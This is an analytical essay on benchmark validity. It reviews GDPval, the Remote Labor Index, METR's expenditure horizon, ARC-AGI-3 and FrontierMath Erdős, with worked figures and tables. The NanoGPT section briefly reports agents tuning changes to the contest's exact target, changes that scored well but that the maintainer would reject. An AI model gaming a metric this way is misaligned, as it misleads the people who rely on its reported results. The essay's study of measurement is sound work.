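A test can meet all these requirements and still not predict anything useful beyond its own results. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 papers on AI evaluation. Of those papers, 83% covered technical performance, 30% covered human-centred evaluation and only 15% combined the two.

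Medicine provides an example of how to check a benchmark against real work. MedQA is a benchmark of exam questions, each describing a patient and offering several answers. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) pairs it with hospital records that contain a doctor's notes and the decision that followed. Researchers can then test whether a model that answers the exam questions well also makes good decisions from the notes. A programming benchmark could be checked against a company's past requests in the same way.

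A correlation between scores and outcomes isn't enough if both just rise over time. Benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue both rose in 2025, and they would have correlated even if customers had cared about something else. Comparing models from the same month is more informative, as is checking whether a larger gain on the test goes with a larger gain at work.

Cronbach and Meehl describe how coaching in schools can be used to check a test. If coaching raises pupils' test scores, the test is a valid measure of their ability if their schoolwork also improves, and a poor one if it doesn't. Researchers could apply the same check to reinforcement learning by comparing a model's performance before and after a round of training, both on the benchmark and on a random sample of real requests. This would show how much of a higher score carries over to work much more directly than any search for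 leaked answers.

The outcome can also be a poor measure. Cronbach and Meehl point out that psychiatrists' ratings of a trait may be no more valid than the test they are supposed to check. Counts of code changes have the same weakness. It is safer to use several imperfect outcomes than one, such as working time, later corrections and the opinion of the person who made the request.

Validation should estimate how valid a test is rather than simply declare it valid or invalid. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a creativity test that correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, although creativity is supposed to be independent of knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, the same calculation tentatively suggests that at least 36%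 of the variation reflects creativity, which would put the share between 36% and 84%. Publishing such a range for a benchmark would help forecasters far more than the usual claim that the benchmark measures reasoning.

### Secrecy, realism and renewal

Some of these requirements conflict. Secret tasks are much less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders can't check them for errors. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for results on individual tasks, because a single score per benchmark gives too little evidence of validity. Benchmark developers can publish which model solved which task, along with each task's length and subject, and still keep the text secret. They can also let independent auditors read the tasks, and can publish old tasks once they have replaced them. Keeping some tasks public and others secret can also help detect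 leaks, because a model that does much better on the public ones may have seen them before.

Making a test more realistic costs money. Bean and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions are easy to score but rarely resemble real use, while free-text answers are more realistic but cost more to evaluate. Kwa adds that METR has to balance realism against diversity and the cost of building and running tasks. Fifty very realistic tasks that all come from the same two companies may be worse than 300 simpler ones. Realistic tasks also aren't automatically valid. Messick warns that the rich context of a lifelike task can contain clues that help people succeed without the skill being tested.

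New tasks protect a benchmark against leaks and saturation but make scores harder to compare over time. The usual solution is to keep some old tasks for a while and run several older models on the new ones, as METR did for Time Horizon 1.1. Each change of tasks still adds some error. If ten yearly changes each shifted the scale by about 10% in a random direction, the total error would typically be about 32%, or less than half a doubling. If every change shifted it upwards, the scale would end up 2.6 times too high, including 1.4 doublings that never happened. Checking for errors in a consistent direction therefore matters more than eliminating the error from every change.

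No existing test comes close to meeting all the requirements, but cheap, imperfect tests are still worth having. Kwa says METR did the minimum work needed to establish a sufficiently robust result because building tasks and timing people were so expensive. METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. Even if METR underestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, its long-run growth rate would be off by one doubling in 13, or about 8%.

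The same error affects claims about recent progress much more. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, horizons rose from one hour to 12, or about 3.6 doublings, so an error of one doubling would change the growth rate by 28%. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that METR could have misjudged the 2025 acceleration in this way, because most of the longer tasks had no human timings.

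A sensible budget would cover a cheap test of every new model to track the trend, and an expensive test perhaps once a year to check whether the cheap one still predicts performance on realistic work.

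## Newer benchmarks built on realistic work

Since 2025, several teams have built benchmarks that meet some of these requirements. Their tasks are more realistic or less likely to leak than those of older tests, but the benchmarks usually cost more to run or cover a narrower range of work.

### Office work that experts compare blind

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers an unusually wide range of jobs. Its 44 occupations, which include editors, social workers and estate agents, are the highest-earning ones that people do mainly on a computer in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

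For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI's product with the professional's without knowing which was which. When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and the experts rated 47.6% of its products at least as good as the human ones. Several models later passed 50%, and the best reached about 74%.

GDPval can include work that software can't score because people judge the results. But two experts judging the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time. They would agree this often if each picked the worse product 17.6% of the time. At that error rate, a model that was really better on 90% of tasks would win only 76% of the comparisons. Some of the disagreement is probably a matter of taste, which training the judges wouldn't remove. The comparisons also weren't perfectly blind, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

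Expert judges are also expensive. For its published charts, the team collected 1,980 comparisons per model, nine for each task. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about a working year of expert time. An automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute.

Each GDPval request states exactly what to do, an important weakness the benchmark shares with older tests. When the team cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The benchmark also excludes tasks that depend on a company's own software, confidential personal data or talking to other people.

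The team estimated how much time a professional would save by trying the model once, checking the result and redoing the task if the result isn't good enough. If a person needs $H$ minutes for the task and $R$ minutes to review the model's work, and the model needs $M$ minutes and wins with probability $w$, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{H}{M + R + (1-w)H}$$

For GPT-5, the professional's time $H$ was 404 minutes, the review time $R$ was 109 minutes, the model's time $M$ was about 4.5 minutes and the win rate $w$ was 39%. The model worked 90 times as fast as the professional, but the professional would finish only 1.12 times as fast with its help. At a win rate of 74%, the professional would finish about 1.8 times as fast. Even a model that won every time would make the work only 3.6 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes. Productivity therefore doesn't necessarily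 rise as fast as the win rate.

The calculation leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing products (nearly 2% of all its products) as catastrophic, for instance because they gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. The most common rating for losing products was "acceptable but subpar", so many would still have been usable.

### Why freelance projects give a bleaker picture

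*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, introduced a benchmark of complete paid freelance projects. AI does far worse on such projects than on GDPval. MIT FutureTech put the failure rate on freelance projects above 95%, while the best model on GDPval at least matched the professional about three-quarters of the time.

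Both results can be right, for the same reason that full-completion scores on OSWorld 2.0 are so much lower than partial-credit ones. Suppose a project has five parts, the client needs all of them, and the model's chance of getting each part right equals its GDPval score:

| Success on each part | Success on the whole project |
|---|---|
| 47.6% | 2.4% |
| 74% | 22% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

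In this example, a model could produce nearly half of the parts to a professional standard and still fail almost every project. Real parts, like real checkpoints, are not independent, but scores on a benchmark of whole projects can still stay near zero while scores on a benchmark of single products rise steadily.

Task length probably matters too. Models do best on GDPval tasks that take up to two hours, and their win rates fall steadily as tasks get longer. A freelancer may also have to work out what the client wants, whereas GDPval supplies all the context in advance.

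The two benchmarks therefore show different trends. OpenAI's models improved on GDPval in roughly a straight line, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. A forecaster who had only GDPval might have expected AI to take over many freelance jobs soon, while one who had only the results for whole projects might have concluded that AI had barely improved at paid work.

For now, GDPval is better than the Remote Labor Index at distinguishing between models. By the formula for task information, a task that a model has a 4% chance of completing provides less than a sixth as much information about the model as a task it has a 50% chance of completing. The Remote Labor Index has more room to measure future progress, and a high score on it would be much stronger evidence that AI can replace freelancers. A high win rate on GDPval is better evidence that AI can produce a good first draft of a document.

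### When people become the better buy

A benchmark that reports only success or failure leaves out the cost of the attempt. METR (2026) proposes measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and human workers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people for the same money at smaller budgets, and less at larger ones.

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight AI chips (GPUs). Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR explained in an earlier note (2026) that such contests are useful because researchers can compare agents' contributions with human progress over time.

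To estimate the cost of an improvement, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. These took about 142 hours of work and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. A language model's estimate, based on the code changes for the recent records, was 10 hours per 1%. The model's estimates for the six records were too low by a factor of 1.58, and correcting for this gives 16 hours. At $150 an hour, a 1% speed-up costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

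If $S(x)$ is the percentage speed-up an agent has achieved after spending $x$ dollars, the expenditure horizon $x^*$ is the point where

$$S(x^*) = \frac{x^*}{2{,}500}$$

METR started the agents from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 on its own running costs and on experiments. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest. After spending $3,300, it had made training about 1.3% faster, the same improvement people would have made for that money. By the end of its run, the improvement had reached only about 1.5%, while $10,000 of human work would have made training 4% faster.

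GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. Their runs had appeared to make progress, but training times vary from run to run, and the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

The results depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

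Raising the assumed human cost tenfold makes Opus 4.8's horizon 120 times as long. At the lowest assumed cost, GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.8. The $14,400 is more than METR spent on the run, so using that figure means assuming that the agent would have found nothing more with further spending.

The true human cost could easily differ from METR's estimate. The 95% interval for the correction factor alone is 1.07 to 2.62, which corresponds to a cost of about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. METR also left out the time contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas. One contributor estimated this at about 500 hours over 18 records, or 28 per record, more than the average of 24 hours for the six records in the interviews.

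The agents also had an inefficient set-up. They had constant access to 32 GPUs, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. People typically worked with a single GPU, and METR ignored their computing costs because they were small. But a cheaper set-up would help only to a limited extent. Opus 4.8's maximum speed-up was 1.5%, so without better ideas its horizon couldn't exceed $3,750, even if its work were free.

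METR asked the contest's maintainer which changes he would accept. He would keep about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but most of the changes adjusted settings in ways that wouldn't help with other models. Some worked only because the agent had tuned them to the contest's exact target. A score in dollars can therefore reward changes that the maintainer would reject.

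The choice of starting point affects the risk of leaks. In trial runs from a record set in 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 openly applied improvements it remembered from later records. METR excluded these runs from its estimates. When METR asked the models about records set after March 2026, none showed knowledge of them. But the newer starting point already included some work by AI, which left fewer easy improvements for an agent to find.

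The contest also provides evidence on $\beta$, which measures how quickly research ideas run out. As the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, the human effort needed for each 1% reduction stayed about the same. This implies that $\beta$ is near zero, which would strengthen the feedback from AI-driven research. METR doubts that the effort would stay stable over a wider range, and NanoGPT is far smaller than the models AI companies sell.

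METR concludes that agents working alone had little effect on progress in the contest, where people had put in about $250,000 worth of work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so current horizons may be longer. The study also didn't measure people working with AI, which is how most AI research happens. If agents ever keep finding ideas for at least as long as people do, the two curves will no longer cross and there will be no expenditure horizon.

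### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, is much less like paid work, but it tests an ability that many jobs require. The model plays a simple game without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The games use no language and require no outside knowledge, so a model can't get far by remembering facts.

People can solve all the games. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. For the comparison, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

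Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%, when the benchmark came out in March 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the standard harness. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own system for managing the model's memory, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter.

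Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
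| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra solved nearly everything even at the lowest settings. It could evidently work out the rules, so it probably lost most of those points with the standard harness because its notes were missing information. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting, costing about $17,000 instead of $26,000 at maximum effort.

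A trend line should use 62.7%, because ARC Prize tests models from different companies with the same standard harness. A line from 0.50% to 99.9% would mix model improvement with the effect of a better memory system. Opus 4.6 might also have scored above 0.50% with a system designed for it. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) similarly treats ARC-AGI-3 without its images, or with a different description, as a separate environment.

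The 99.9% result better reflects what AI can now do. OpenAI cites it in its launch announcement, and customers who can use the same memory system have little reason to care how Astra performs without it. The Provider Adapter arguably also makes comparisons with people fairer, since people remember their earlier moves without having to choose what to write down. However, ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and will publish both results from now on.

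With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games.

The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most real projects. ARC Prize itself doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The benchmark gives good evidence that models can learn unfamiliar rules from experience, but no study yet connects its scores to success at work.

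### Mathematics problems with no known answer

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, guards against leaks by using only unsolved problems, whose answers a model can't have memorised. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 still open in August 2026, he chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it.

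The model has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and software then checks every step. This avoids disagreements between judges and most scoring errors. Some other benchmarks of open problems require the model to find an object with certain properties, which may not exist. In this benchmark, a model can also succeed by showing that the conjecture is false.

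Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

Astra also disproved a third conjecture, from 1931, which Erdős had called perhaps his first serious problem. This solution doesn't count because it cost $405, and Epoch AI later removed solutions that had cost more than $300. It did so because it hadn't known Astra's prices when it ran the test and had unintentionally given it nearly twice the planned budget.

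With so few successes, the scores alone are weak evidence of which model is better. A model that fails all 68 problems could still have a true success rate of up to 4.3%, by the formula for a perfect record applied to failures, which is higher than Astra's 3%. Repeated attempts provide better evidence. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, so its successes were not just luck. The other models failed on both problems.

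Epoch AI also made many more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems for a total of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Each solved problem cost about $10,000 in the benchmark run and $44,000 overall. The overall figure includes the cost of solving some problems again, so it overstates how quickly the returns fall.

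These costs include failed attempts, which announcements of AI discoveries usually leave out. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about this omission. Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate or tell whether it is rising.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. The benchmark score measures what a model can do for $300 per problem, which may therefore be far less than AI can do with more money or a better method.

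The new solutions will also end the protection against leaks. Epoch AI can remove problems that were solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. If it removed all 17 solved problems, 51 would remain, and Astra's official score on them would be zero because both problems it solved are among the 17. Models could still be compared fairly, but the trend would no longer include the first successes.

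Requiring proofs in Lean can make models look weaker than they are. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the proof relied on a result that wasn't yet in Lean's library. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can find a good question, which is often the harder part of research.

### How the five compare

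FrontierMath Erdős is the benchmark most closely linked to a real-world outcome, since a solution is itself a research result. GDPval covers far more kinds of work, but nobody has yet checked whether its scores predict what happens in a workplace.

| | Range | Realism | Reliability | Cost | Resistance to leaks | Link to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPval** | 44 occupations | High, but with complete instructions | Experts agree 71% of the time | About a working year of grading per model | Weak, since the 220 graded tasks are public | Estimated time savings |
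| **Remote Labor Index** | Remote freelance work | Very high, with whole projects | Few successes, so models are hard to tell apart | Probably high, since projects are large | Depends on keeping the projects secret | Close for freelance work |
| **Expenditure horizon** | One research problem so far | High, but on a small scale | Very sensitive to the assumed human cost | Up to $10,000 per run | Good only from a recent starting point | Close for this problem, after the maintainer's review |
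| **ARC-AGI-3** | Unfamiliar games | Low | Precise scoring, but very sensitive to the harness | About $17,000 to $50,000 per run of Astra | Good, with new games and hidden test sets | Unknown |
| **FrontierMath Erdős** | 68 conjectures in pure mathematics | High, apart from the need for Lean | Near-certain checking, but very few successes | About $20,000 per model | Complete until someone solves a problem | Direct |
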